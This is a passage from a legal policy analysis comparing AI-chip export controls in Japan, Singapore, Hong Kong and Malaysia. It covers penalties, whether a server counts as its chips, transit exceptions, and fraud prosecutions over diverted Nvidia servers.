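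The Act does not mention AI chips. Appended Table 1 of the Export Trade Control Order, a Cabinet order, lists broad types of goods in numbered items. A METI ordinance sets the technical limits for each type, and a METI notice explains the terms. Item 7 already covered "integrated circuits", so METI could add advanced chips by changing only the ordinance and the notice. It published both amendments on 3 April 2025, and they took effect eight weeks later, according to METI's May 2025 slides on the amendments. The Diet, Japan's parliament, did not have to vote, and the existing penalties applied to the new entry as soon as it took effect.

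FEFTA has higher maximum penalties for goods connected with weapons of mass destruction:

| | Most listed goods, including chips | Goods connected with weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | 7 years | 10 years |
| Fine for a person | ¥20 million | ¥30 million |
| Fine for a company | ¥700 million | ¥1 billion |

The maximum fine is the amount in the table or five times the value of the goods, whichever is greater. The current fines date from an amendment that took effect in October 2017, which Mondaq's *Japan implements amendment of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* describes as strengthening the penalties. METI can also ban an offender from exporting for up to three years.

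Ten B300 servers cost about NT$100 million at the market price reported in the Keelung case. Because Japan's maximum fine is linked to the value of the goods, it would be equivalent to about NT$500 million for those servers. That is roughly six times the profit the buyer would make at the margins alleged in that case, whereas Taiwan's maximum fine would equal only a small part of that profit.

Unlike Taiwan's Article 27, FEFTA also punishes attempts to export goods without a permit, so the police can act before the goods leave Japan. In a 2014 customs case about baby eel smuggling, Japan's Supreme Court found that an attempt had begun once the smugglers had put false inspection stickers on their suitcases at the airport. By the same test, an attempt would probably have begun once a forwarder had handed over servers with false papers for a flight to Hong Kong, but probably not while the servers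 were in a Tokyo warehouse and the owner was looking for a Chinese customer.

The offence requires intent, because Japan's Penal Code punishes carelessness only where a statute provides for it. Intent includes recognising that an export is probably illegal and going ahead anyway. A forwarder who honestly believed a certificate describing the servers as uncontrolled should escape conviction. METI can deal with careless exporters more mildly under the Act's compliance standards, which require businesses that handle listed goods to check what they export.

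### Japan's entry for advanced chips

The chip entry is clause *yo* (ヨ) of Article 6(1) in METI's ordinance. The first version covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000 that could exchange data with chips other than volatile memory at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Unlike the European examples of programmable devices, METI's notice expressly includes graphics processors, so the entry clearly can cover a B300.

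The test for connection speed had the same weakness as the one the United States abandoned in 2023. Nvidia's H800 was a version of the H100 for Chinese customers, with a slower chip-to-chip link of 400 gigabytes a second. Because of that slower link, it would probably have been outside Japan's first entry even though its TPP was more than twice the limit.

METI removed the connection test, effective 14 February 2026. METI's December 2025 slides describe this as a change of wording, but it extended the entry to fast chips with slow connections. The entry now covers chips that have at least one digital processor and a TPP of 6,000 or more. It no longer mentions analogue computing units, so purely analogue chips may no longer be covered.

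Japan also adopted the American method of counting, including the rule against using the faster "sparse" rate. METI's first draft of the notice seems to have kept an American number by mistake. Its example for 16-bit arithmetic gave 150 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second, which gives a TPP of 4,800, the American limit. METI later corrected the figure to 187.5 trillion, which gives the Japanese limit of 6,000.

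The two limits lead to different results for some chips:

| Chip | TPP | American top tier (3A090.a) | Japanese entry since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | Covered | Covered |
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | Covered | Covered |
| Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip | 4,992 | Covered | Not covered |
| Hypothetical data-centre chip on a 300 mm² die | 2,000 | Covered because of its density | Not covered |

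These are calculations from published specifications, and METI makes the final decision on any particular model. Japan has no density test, so a Japanese exporter can ship large numbers of smaller chips that would need a licence under American rules. The Japanese entry also has no exclusion for gaming hardware. The chip in Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700 based on the company's advertised figures, so a shop that sends one abroad may need a permit.

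Japan therefore has a narrower equivalent of 3A090. The B300 has been well above the limit since the entry took effect, and its connections were also fast enough for the first version of the entry to cover it.

### Whether a server counts as its chips

A METI circular of July 2024 confirms that item 8, which covers computers, still uses adjusted peak performance (APP), the older 64-bit measure. The limit appears to be 70 weighted teraflops (WT), because a May 2025 classification form from CISTEC, Japan's main private centre for export-control advice, treats computers between 24 and 70 WT as unlisted.

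An eight-chip B300 server is far below that limit and almost certainly falls outside the computer entry, but the older H100 server may fall within it. The METI slides on the two rounds of amendments show no new item 8 entry based on TPP, and therefore no equivalent of the American 4A090.

A defence lawyer could use this gap to argue that METI chose not to control AI servers because of the chips inside them. The United States has one entry for chips and another for computers containing them, while Japan has only the first. The lawyer could also cite the December 2025 slides, which include a new entry for modules, assemblies and equipment that contain certain programmable chips, as evidence that METI knew how to control a finished product on the basis of its chips.

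The prosecution has a better argument. METI generally treats a listed part as still controlled inside another product if it is a main element of that product and is easy to remove. A part usually counts as a main element if it is worth more than a tenth of the whole. The eight B300 chips are the main reason to buy the server and account for far more than a tenth of its value.

Item 7 also has a special rule that excludes some electronic parts designed for use in other goods. In the December 2025 slides, the rule applies to clauses *i*, *ro* and *nu* of the integrated-circuit entry, but not to clause *yo*. An exporter therefore cannot use the rule to take a B300 off the list because Nvidia designed it for a server.

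Exporting a B300 server from Japan probably requires a permit. An exporter should get a written classification from the manufacturer and, if it treats the server as uncontrolled, ask METI before shipping. METI could settle the question with a short addition to item 8 covering computers that contain clause *yo* chips.

METI can approve exports that require a permit. Its *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) states that the aim is to keep advanced items from countries and regions that develop weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons. A Chinese cloud company with no military customers could apply on that basis, and FEFTA has no equivalent of the American presumption of denial. The smuggler in the test shipment would still commit the offence by not applying, even if METI might have granted the permit.

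### The catch-all control

If a court decided that B300 servers were not listed, the prosecutor would have to rely on the catch-all control. METI introduced this control in April 2002 for weapons of mass destruction and later extended it to conventional weapons. The conventional-weapons part used to be weak for exports to China because, in practice, exporters needed a permit only after METI had told them to apply for one.

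A revision in force since 9 October 2025 puts more responsibility on exporters. It divides unlisted goods into two categories and puts certain semiconductors in the one with a higher risk of military use (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025). Baker McKenzie's *Updates regarding export controls and sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2025) gives machine tools, integrated circuits and drone parts as examples of goods whose exporters must now judge the risk themselves. Whether a complete server is in the higher-risk category depends on how the schedule describes it, so an exporter cannot assume that "semiconductors" includes computers.

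A higher-risk item can now come under the control because of what the exporter knows about its intended use, who the buyer is, or a notification from METI. Exporters check the buyer against the foreign end-user list. This list previously covered only weapons of mass destruction and missiles, but METI (2025) added organisations that call for checks because of possible links to conventional weapons. According to MLex's *Japan adds 87 entities to export control list over WMD, arms concerns* (2025), the list then had 835 groups in 15 countries and regions, far fewer than Taiwan's entity list. A listing in Japan does not ban exports to that organisation, since the exporter may be able to show that the goods are plainly not for weapons.

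None of this applies to an ordinary civilian buyer. Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen wants ten servers to run a shopping assistant. It is not on the list and has no known military customers, so the exporter would not have to apply for a permit because of the company's identity or stated use. A permit could be required if the exporter learned that a weapons laboratory would use the servers, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the exporter knew.

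METI's power to notify is more useful, because it is much easier to prove that an exporter ignored a notification than that it knew of a weapons programme. But METI has to know about a shipment before it leaves and have grounds for suspecting a weapons-related use. A warning from Taiwanese investigators could alert METI in time, but a tip that the servers were going to a commercial data centre in China would not give it those grounds.

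### When a permit is needed for goods passing through Japan

Article 48 applies to goods leaving Japan whether or not they were made there. If a Tokyo company imports Taiwanese servers and later sells them to Hong Kong, it needs the same permit as a Japanese manufacturer. Prosecutors would not have to show that Hong Kong is a restricted destination, because listed chips need a permit wherever they are sent. In Taiwan, by contrast, the criminal offence depends on a notice that restricts only certain areas.

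Article 4 of the Export Trade Control Order contains exceptions to Article 48, including one for goods that carriers unload temporarily in Japan and send on under a bill of lading or air waybill that already names a destination outside Japan. The exception does not cover weapons, and it can also be unavailable if the goods may be for weapons of mass destruction or METI has told the sender to apply for a licence.

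Whether the exception covers the test shipment therefore depends on the air waybill. If the waybill from Taipei names Hong Kong as the destination and the servers only change aircraft in Tokyo, the exception probably applies, and nobody needs a Japanese permit. If the waybill ends in Tokyo and someone there issues a new one for Hong Kong, the exception does not apply, even if the crates never leave the customs warehouse. A smuggler who names Japan as the destination to reassure Taiwanese customs officers therefore cannot use Japan's transit exception.

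Japanese law places few limits on what a foreign buyer does with servers once they have lawfully left Japan. Japan has no general re-export control like the American one. For some bulk permits, METI requires exporters to obtain a written pledge from the user, but a buyer who breaks the pledge abroad does not by that act alone commit a Japanese export offence. The original exporter could be liable if it knew that the declared destination was false, because the permit would not cover the real transaction.

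A Japanese company can also arrange a sale without bringing the goods to Japan. Article 25 controls some trade between foreign countries, but it is aimed at arms and goods for weapons of mass destruction. A Tokyo trader that buys servers in Taiwan and has them flown straight to Hong Kong for a commercial customer would probably not need a permit. FEFTA applies to what a Japanese company's staff do abroad on its business, but a prosecutor would still have to show that FEFTA restricts the transaction.

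| Movement of the servers | Japanese permit? | Who could face an export charge in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Change of aircraft in Tokyo on a waybill from Taipei to Hong Kong | Normally no | Normally nobody |
| Waybill to Tokyo, then a new one to Hong Kong without import | Probably yes | The person who sends them on, and anyone who organised it |
| Import into Japan, then export to Hong Kong | Probably yes | The exporter, its company, and anyone who organised it |
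| Export from Japan to Singapore with a permit, then resale to China | Yes for the first leg only | The exporter, if it knew the declared destination was false |
| Sale by a Tokyo company, shipped directly from Taiwan to Hong Kong | Probably no | Probably nobody |

Under the Customs Act, an exporter must also declare goods to customs and prove that it has any permit another law requires. Exporting without clearance, or with a false declaration or document, is a separate offence, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to ¥10 million, again with a higher limit based on the value of the goods. A false certificate describing the B300 servers as uncontrolled could support a customs charge and also show that the exporter intended to evade FEFTA.

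The customs charge is particularly useful when the server's classification is in doubt. If the exporter described the servers as ordinary office computers, the prosecutor could focus on that false description. The charge is less useful against an exporter who accurately declares the model, value and destination but honestly and wrongly believes that no permit is needed.

### The Japanese leg, and the servers that left in April 2026

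If a company in Japan receives the servers in the test shipment and sends them on to Hong Kong without a permit, the people responsible probably commit an offence under Japanese export law. The prosecutor need only prove that the servers contained listed chips, that they left Japan without a permit, and that the defendant knew the relevant facts. There is no need to prove that the servers were bound for mainland China, that the buyer was military, or that anyone lied in Taiwan.

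Organisers outside Japan could also be liable, because Japanese law treats people who carry out a crime together as joint offenders. A manager in Taipei who instructs a Tokyo company to forward the servers takes part in an offence committed in Japan. Bringing that manager to trial is harder, since Japan and Taiwan have no extradition treaty. Japan can prosecute the Tokyo company more easily, but a shell company may have no money to pay the fine.

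The same reasoning applies to the eight B300 servers that, according to Taiwanese prosecutors, left Japan for Hong Kong on 11 April 2026. The revised chip entry had by then been in force for almost two months. If the allegations are correct and nobody obtained a permit, exporting the servers was probably an offence under FEFTA. Japan may therefore have had a direct export charge available for these eight servers, while Taiwan had none for any of the 74.

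In late May, Japanese customs authorities and METI did not comment on the case and would not confirm whether they had contacted Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China*. The article described the choice of Japan as surprising, given the country's reputation for strict customs enforcement. That reputation may have been part of the attraction, since a shipment to Japan looks less suspicious than one to a known smuggling hub. After the August indictment, 三村 (2026) examined the case for Japanese readers in *台湾、AIサーバー不正輸出事件でNVIDIA・Supermicroの関係者含む9人起訴*, using official material from Taiwan and the United States.

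Officials may be investigating without having said so publicly. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge with this maximum sentence, so they would have until 2031 for the April shipment. They would need the export declaration from Japan, the Taiwanese sales records and proof of which chips were in the crates. The manufacturer's serial numbers could connect all three.

A Japanese offence also helps American prosecutors seek extradition. If the export from Tokyo broke FEFTA, their request would not have to depend on finding fraud or forgery, though Japan could still refuse to extradite its own citizens.

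### Why prosecutors may be cautious

A failed case against Ohkawara Kakohki, a manufacturer in Yokohama, will probably affect how Japanese prosecutors handle cases where a product's classification is disputed. In March 2020 Tokyo police arrested the company's president and two colleagues on suspicion of exporting spray dryers without a permit. These machines turn liquids into powder and have many ordinary uses, but some can also process biological agents. Japan's export-control list covered only dryers whose interior the user could sterilise or disinfect without taking the machine apart.

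Police argued that running the dryer empty and hot would kill enough bacteria to meet that test. METI officials had at first doubted this reading. The company's experiments showed that parts of the machine did not get hot enough, and prosecutors dropped the charges in July 2021, days before the trial was due to begin. By then two of the men had spent almost eleven months in detention. The third, Shizuo Aishima, had died of cancer after courts repeatedly refused him bail. In May 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the arrests and the indictment were unlawful and awarded about ¥166 million in damages.

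METI has since revised the rule. Its December 2025 slides replace the old term for killing microbes with a narrower term for disinfection, and refer exporters to new guidance on how the new term applies to spray dryers. For the related entry on filtration equipment, the definition now specifies using chemicals to reduce the number of microbes. A theory based on dry heat would be much harder to fit into that wording.

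A charge over AI chips would be safer in one respect, because TPP comes from the manufacturer's published figures, whereas whether a spray dryer meets the test depends on how the machine behaves. The B300's TPP is nine times the limit, so small disagreements about the calculation would not bring it below the limit.

The status of the complete server is closer to the problem in the Ohkawara case, because it depends on how officials interpret a rule that does not mention the product. Prosecutors would be wise to get METI's written view before any arrest, and to ask whether METI held that view before the export. An interpretation that officials adopted only after police had found a suspect would be open to the same criticism as the dry-heat interpretation. Prosecutors may also prefer to start with a case involving false papers, where a customs charge could survive if the FEFTA charge failed.

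This caution could let some smugglers escape, but it also protects companies that made an honest mistake about a technical entry. If METI published a clear rule on servers, exporters would know when to apply for a licence, and a defendant who ignored the rule would find it harder to claim a misunderstanding.

### Changing the rules without a new crime

Japan's recent reforms have widened the existing offence by changing its lists and permit rules, but have not created a crime specific to AI chips. The catch-all revision followed an April 2024 interim report by the Subcommittee on Security Export Control Policy, a METI advisory body, according to METI (2025). Officials made the revision by amending orders under FEFTA. A separate change to the list added the chip entry.

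A chip-specific crime would add little to the present penalties, which already exceed the likely profit. The gaps concern which transactions need a permit. METI could add servers to item 8, and the Cabinet could require permits for listed chips that change aircraft in Japan on their way to China. The transit rule would cover smugglers who use a through waybill, but it would also require airlines and forwarders to identify listed chips among goods they now move between flights without an export permit.

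Sales that a Tokyo company arranges directly between Taiwan and Hong Kong are harder to deal with. Japan could extend its control on trade between foreign countries to listed chips, but honest traders would then need permission for goods that never enter Japan. The Act is based on the principle that foreign transactions are free, with only the minimum necessary state control, as Japan told the United Nations in a 2022 report published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Requiring permission only for sales bound for China and a few other destinations would fit that principle better than requiring it worldwide.

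## Singapore and Hong Kong: trading hubs that do not enforce other countries' unilateral controls

Like Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong punish the unlicensed export of listed goods. But their lists follow multilateral agreements that have no entry for AI chips, and both governments decline to enforce another country's unilateral controls. Singapore's prosecutors have instead charged people with fraud for allegedly lying to server manufacturers about who would use the machines. Fraud carries a far longer sentence than Singapore's export offence, but it applies only if someone lied.

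### What Singapore's export law forbids

Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* makes it an offence to export, transship or bring in transit "strategic goods" without a permit. Goods are in transit if they leave on the same ship or aircraft without being unloaded. They are transshipped if they are unloaded and reloaded under a through air waybill, or a similar document, that names a foreign destination and no recipient in Singapore. Taking goods out of Singapore in any other way is an export. Because the Act covers all three movements, a smuggler gains nothing by arguing that goods passing through Singapore were never exported.

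Singapore's permit rules are looser for goods passing through. In *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*, slides for a customs seminar, Feroz (2025) explains that transshipment and transit need a permit if the goods are on two separate lists. Other strategic goods need one only if they stay in the free trade zone for more than 21 days after arriving by air, or 45 days by sea. Strategic goods that change aircraft within a few hours will therefore often need no permit.

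A first offender faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to the greater of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, or both. For later convictions, the limits rise to three years and the greater of S$200,000 or four times the value. At the market price reported in the Keelung case, ten B300 servers would be worth about US$3.2 million, so the maximum fine for a first offence would be about US$9.5 million, more than three times the likely profit. But Singapore Customs can instead settle a case for at most S$10,000 per offence, which is too little to deter a smuggler of AI servers.

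The Act does not expressly require an exporter of listed goods to have known they were listed. A court might still require some proof of knowledge, but the wording is more favourable to prosecutors than that of Taiwan's law.

Brokering is a separate offence with the same penalties. It covers people who arrange a sale that will move goods from one foreign country to another. Among listed goods, it applies only to those the minister has specified, which according to Feroz are five military categories covering weapons, ammunition and explosives. People who only provide transport, finance or insurance are exempt.

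This is a large gap, because most of the AI chips sold through Singapore are never delivered there. In the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia billed 22 per cent of its sales to Singapore. Yet a minister told Parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there accounted for less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* (2026). If a Singapore company buys ten servers in Taiwan and has them flown straight to Hong Kong, it exports nothing from Singapore. Adding servers to the control list would not cover such a deal unless the minister also added them to the brokering order.

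### Why an AI server is probably not a strategic good

Singapore last replaced its control list on 1 December 2025. Singapore Customs' *Circular 08/2025* (2025) explains that the new list follows the European Union's 2024 list of dual-use goods. The EU added entries for advanced computing circuits only in its 2025 update, so Singapore did not copy them. Feroz's table of changed codes includes several for electronics but none in the computer chapter, and nothing similar to the American entry 3A090. The Singapore Government Gazette's *Strategic Goods (Control) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) took effect on the same day and mainly update references to other laws.

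That leaves the older computer entry. As in Japan, a B300 server is probably below its limit, while an H100 server may exceed it. A dealer might therefore need a Singaporean permit to export an H100 server but not the newer B300 server, unless the B300 server fell under another entry, such as encryption.

The government could close this gap quickly, without a vote in Parliament. The Act lets the minister publish an order listing any goods that have both military and non-military uses, and AI servers clearly qualify. The obstacle is Singapore's policy of aligning its list with multilateral regimes, which gives officials a reason to leave out the EU-only entries even if they adopt the rest of the EU's 2025 list.

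Singapore's catch-all control applies to unlisted goods that may be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that can deliver them. An exporter needs a permit if officials have told it that the goods are likely to be used this way, or if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that they will be. Someone charged because they had grounds for suspicion can defend themselves by proving that they made all reasonable inquiries and were satisfied with the answers.

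"Reasonable grounds to suspect" is fairly easy to prove, but the catch-all covers few buyers. It covers a warhead laboratory. It covers a Chinese army unit that wants servers to analyse drone footage only if the work is connected with one of those weapons. The commercial cloud company in the test shipment is well outside it.

### Singapore's position on American controls

Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory*, a circular issued in April 2025, set out Singapore's policy and noted that several countries had imposed unilateral controls on advanced chips. The authorities promised to act against anyone who used "fraudulent or dishonest practices" to evade export controls that applied to them (quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Singapore warns companies about using it to circumvent other nations chip export*, 2025). Reed Smith's *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing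 other countries export controls* takes the circular to mean that the authorities expect compliance with more than Singapore's own rules.

A court cannot convict a trader for ignoring that expectation, which is only set out in a circular, so the authorities still need to show that the trader broke a Singaporean statute. The words "fraudulent or dishonest" indicate which statutes they had in mind.

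The policy is also neutral between trading partners. In the slides, Feroz tells businesses not to use their links with Singapore to evade any partner's export controls, which would include China's. Singapore can act against the smuggling of American chips by prosecuting people for lying, without adopting an American policy towards China.

The government kept to this position when Washington named Singapore as a diversion risk in November 2026 and began requiring licences for chips sent there. "We do not enforce America's export controls," Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He added that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a conduit, and that the two governments were working on a way to share information so that the United States could enforce its controls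 itself. A week earlier he had offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore, the paper reported in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

The export-control Act may complicate that mechanism. It lets officers demand documents about a shipment, but they need the consent of whoever controls a document to pass it to a foreign government for a criminal case, unless the foreign offence involves strategic goods or something usable for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. If B300 servers are not strategic goods, American prosecutors may have trouble getting records collected this way. The restriction does not cover what police gather in a fraud investigation under other laws.

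Singapore has made one small change that could help investigators. In *Circular 09/2025* (2025), Singapore Customs tells traders that it expects full and accurate descriptions of goods in customs declarations, and refers back to the advisory on chips. A declaration that reads "B300 server" is much more useful than one that reads "computer equipment". This expectation is weaker than a new duty to identify AI chips or name their final user.

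### The fraud case over servers sent to Malaysia

In February 2025, Singapore police and customs officers raided several companies after an anonymous tip and arrested nine people, three of whom they charged on 27 February. The case involved servers that went from American manufacturers to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Malaysia did not introduce its own permit for AI chips until that July. Law minister K Shanmugam said that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips and that investigators did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination, according to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips* (2025).

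The first charges against Aaron Woon and Alan Wei concerned purchases of about US$250 million from Dell and Super Micro. Those against Li Ming concerned about US$140 million. In July 2026 prosecutors added charges, and for the first time charged companies, as reported in CNA's *S$55 million Good Class Bungalow seized in connection with Nvidia chip movement* (2026). By mid-November they had charged five people and six companies:

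| People charged | Main allegation | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim, of the Aperia group | They told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user | 20 years for fraud |
| Li Ming, controller of Luxuriate Your Life | He told Super Micro that his company would hold the servers and lease them out | 20 years for fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe, of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | He consented to the two companies buying servers they had reason to believe came from Aperia's fraud | 10 years for each money-laundering charge |

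The Aperia allegations cover the period from November 2023 to February 2025. Prosecutors also accuse Wei of using about S$38 million in criminal proceeds to help buy a house worth S$55 million, which police have barred him from selling. His lawyers said that he and the Aperia companies would contest every charge, and asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. The American rules did change repeatedly in those years, but a rule change does not affect whether a statement about who will use a server is true. The argument is therefore stronger on intent or sentence than on whether the statement was false.

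The charges against Shi are the most interesting legally because they do not require him to have told a manufacturer anything. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia* (2026) reports that Superphi and NJ Global bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* (2026) puts the servers' value at more than US$100 million. Prosecutors treat the servers as the benefit of a fraud, so anyone who buys them with reasonable grounds to believe this may commit a money-laundering offence. For each charge, each company faces a fine of up to S$1 million or twice the value of the benefit, whichever is higher.

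This lets prosecutors pursue later buyers in a chain of sales. The case against those buyers still depends on Aperia having committed fraud, because otherwise the servers were not the proceeds of fraud. Shi and his companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027, and the other defendants' cases were still pending in November. No court has yet decided whether a false end-user statement about AI servers is fraud on the manufacturer.

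### What a fraud charge requires, and what it misses

Prosecutors who charge fraud do not have to show that the servers were on a control list or trace them to China, both of which are difficult. If Aperia said it would be the end user and was not, it makes little difference whether the servers stayed in Malaysia.

To prove fraud by false representation, prosecutors must show that the defendant dishonestly made a false statement, but they may not need to prove that the supplier believed it. Cheating, an older offence, also requires a victim whom the lie deceived. It carries up to three years in prison, according to Hogan Lovells' *Recent Singapore decisions highlight sanctions and export controls enforcement*. The case for either offence would be weaker if the supplier knew the truth.

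Several kinds of diversion therefore fall outside fraud:

- A second-hand dealer sells ten servers without asking what they are for.
- The supplier's owner knows that the servers are going to China and accepts the order anyway.
- A data centre in Singapore buys servers for its own use, then gets a better offer from a Chinese company six months later.
- A buyer truthfully names a reseller in another country as its customer, and the reseller sends the servers on without the buyer's knowledge.

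The data centre's resale may break its contract with the supplier, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the data centre already planned to resell when it signed. The same difficulty could arise in the Aperia case, because some of the early charges concern statements that the servers would go only to the authorised recipient. Messages with a Chinese buyer would prove such a plan only if they dated from before the purchase.

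Prosecutors also need evidence from the supplier, which may be in another country. Singapore has been investigating the cloud company Megaspeed since 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers. Minister Josephine Teo said that investigators had received very little support from Super Micro, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). The United States added Megaspeed to its entity list on 23 November 2026, while Singapore was still trying to establish who had used the chips. American officials could act on a risk of diversion, without the proof of a crime that Singapore's prosecutors need.

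The new American licence rule may make these cases easier. *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, a commentary in The Business Times, explains that Singaporean buyers must now give their suppliers detailed information about what happens to the products and who will have access to them. Smugglers will therefore have to make more false statements in writing, to suppliers that have a strong reason to keep the records.

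### Hong Kong's licences and the mainland

Hong Kong's export controls are separate from mainland China's, and a shipment from Hong Kong to Shenzhen is an export under Hong Kong law. The Import and Export Ordinance and the regulations on strategic commodities require a licence both to import and to export listed goods, and transshipment normally involves both steps. Goods that stay on the same ship or aircraft need a licence only if they are on a shorter list of sensitive items. The maximum penalty for importing or exporting strategic commodities without a licence is seven years in prison and an unlimited fine.

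Hong Kong's import licence gives customs officers a chance to stop listed goods on arrival, which Singapore's Act does not. This is probably of little use for AI servers, because Hong Kong bases its list on those of the multilateral regimes. It would have to add its own entry to cover the B300, and that entry would mainly restrict supplies to the rest of China. An exporter should still check the current list, including the entries for encryption and networking. Hong Kong's catch-all control, like Singapore's, is aimed at weapons of mass destruction.

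An H100 server may be a strategic commodity because of its 64-bit performance, so it could need one licence to enter Hong Kong and another to leave for the mainland. Officials would consider the end user and end use. The mainland is not a forbidden destination, and a commercial cloud company with no link to weapons programmes would have a reasonable chance of approval. The American presumption of denial is not a ground for refusal in Hong Kong law.

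Hong Kong's government enforces United Nations Security Council sanctions but refuses to enforce those imposed by individual countries. Chief Executive John Lee repeated this position in October 2022, when a yacht linked to a Russian businessman under Western sanctions anchored in the harbour. The policy leaves no way to enforce sanctions on chips bound for the mainland, because China can veto any Security Council measure against itself and Hong Kong's ordinance on United Nations sanctions covers only measures against places outside China.

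Hong Kong has a fraud offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, for deceit that induces someone to act. If a Hong Kong company lied to a manufacturer, the manufacturer could complain to the police. Singapore's leaders have a strong reason to pursue such a complaint, because their country's access to American chips depends partly on its reputation. Hong Kong has much less to gain, since American rules already treat it as part of China.

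### The test shipment through Singapore

Suppose the ten B300 servers fly from Taiwan to Singapore instead of Japan, then to Hong Kong and the mainland. If no other list entry covers them, the results in Singapore would probably be:

| What happens | Export offence in Singapore? | Other possible charge there |
|---|---|---|
| The servers change aircraft under a waybill from Taipei to Hong Kong | No | None |
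| A Singapore company imports them and sends them to Hong Kong | No | Money laundering, if it had reason to believe they came from a fraud |
| The Singapore company itself told the manufacturer that it would use them | No | Fraud |
| A Singapore company arranges a direct flight from Taiwan to Hong Kong, and nobody asks about the end use | No | None |
| The exporter suspects that the user is a nuclear-weapons laboratory and has no permit | Yes, under the catch-all | Fraud, if it lied to the supplier |

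In the basic version of the test shipment, the buyer lies to a dealer in Taiwan. A prosecutor in Singapore would have to link the false statement to Singapore, for example through an email sent from an office there, or show that the local company knowingly dealt in the proceeds of a foreign crime. Otherwise, it would be up to Taiwan to prosecute the false statement.

The servers could probably enter Hong Kong from Singapore and leave for the mainland without a strategic commodities licence. Traders would still have to list them accurately on cargo documents, since hiding them would be smuggling. If a trader declared ten B300 servers, named the mainland buyer and broke no other customs rule, Hong Kong's prosecutors would have no offence to charge.

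## Malaysia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates: new permits on the transit routes

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore and Hong Kong. In July 2025 its trade ministry published technical limits for AI chips and servers, and announced that anyone exporting them or moving them through the country would need a permit. But the statute behind the announcement, as worded, imposes a duty on exporters only if they know or have reason to believe that the goods may be connected with weapons of mass destruction. Sending servers to an ordinary Chinese cloud company may therefore not be an offence.

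### Listed and unlisted goods

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act controls listed and unlisted goods differently. Section 9 of the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (Parliament of Malaysia, 2010) bars anyone from exporting, transhipping or bringing in transit a "strategic item" without a permit, whatever the buyer intends to do with it. The trade minister lists these items in an order published in the official gazette.

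Section 12 is the catch-all for goods that are not on the list but could be used in a "restricted activity", which means supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people who do. Anyone who has been informed, knows or has reason to believe that an unlisted item will or may be used this way must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it. Officials then decide whether the shipment can go ahead and whether it needs a permit. The offence is failing to notify. Section 12 originally applied only to exports, but Malaysia's *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* added transhipment and transit.

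The reference to transactions makes the catch-all somewhat wider than it first appears. If a Chinese company runs simulations for a missile programme, selling servers to it might be covered even if it wants the servers for a shopping website. The prosecutor would still have to show that the exporter had reason to believe the company did such work. This wider reading would not help the prosecutor in the test shipment, where the buyer is commercial.

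### What the July 2025 notice added

The notice is the *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI). It creates one code, 3U090, for advanced chips and another, 4U090, for computers containing them. The limits and counting rules closely follow the American ones, including the TPP threshold of 4,800 and the density test. The ten B300 servers therefore clearly meet the technical description, and a Malaysian prosecutor would not have to establish that a server counts as its chips, as a Japanese prosecutor would.

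The directive covers advanced chips regardless of their country of origin, as the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) points out, so it would also apply to an equally powerful chip designed and made in China. The ministry, however, described the measure as a permit requirement for chips "of US origin", Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025) reported, and officials have repeated the phrase since.

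This omission helps prosecutors, because a defendant could otherwise dispute whether a B300 from TSMC's Taiwanese factories is of American origin. A legislator who wants to cover Nvidia's products should use technical limits instead of origin, as the directive does.

The directive requires permit applicants to submit a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export-control classification. American officials would start from a presumption of denial for a licence to send B300 servers to China, so the applicant would probably have none to submit. An American refusal could therefore block a Malaysian permit, although a trader who shipped without the permit would be charged under Malaysian law.

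The directive differs from a list entry mainly in its legal basis. A list entry would bring the servers under section 9, where the prosecutor has to prove what the goods were and that they moved without a permit. The directive relies on section 12, where the exporter's knowledge or suspicion about the servers' use also matters. An official, the Strategic Trade Controller, issued it under a power to issue directives on export screening, whereas the minister amends the list by order.

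### Does every shipment need a permit?

The ministry has acted as if the answer were yes. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells exporters to submit an assessment form at least 30 days before shipping any product that meets or might meet the technical limits. It does not ask them to consider first whether the buyer has any link to weapons. In November 2026 the ministry stated that anyone exporting or transiting high-performance American AI chips must have a permit, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026).

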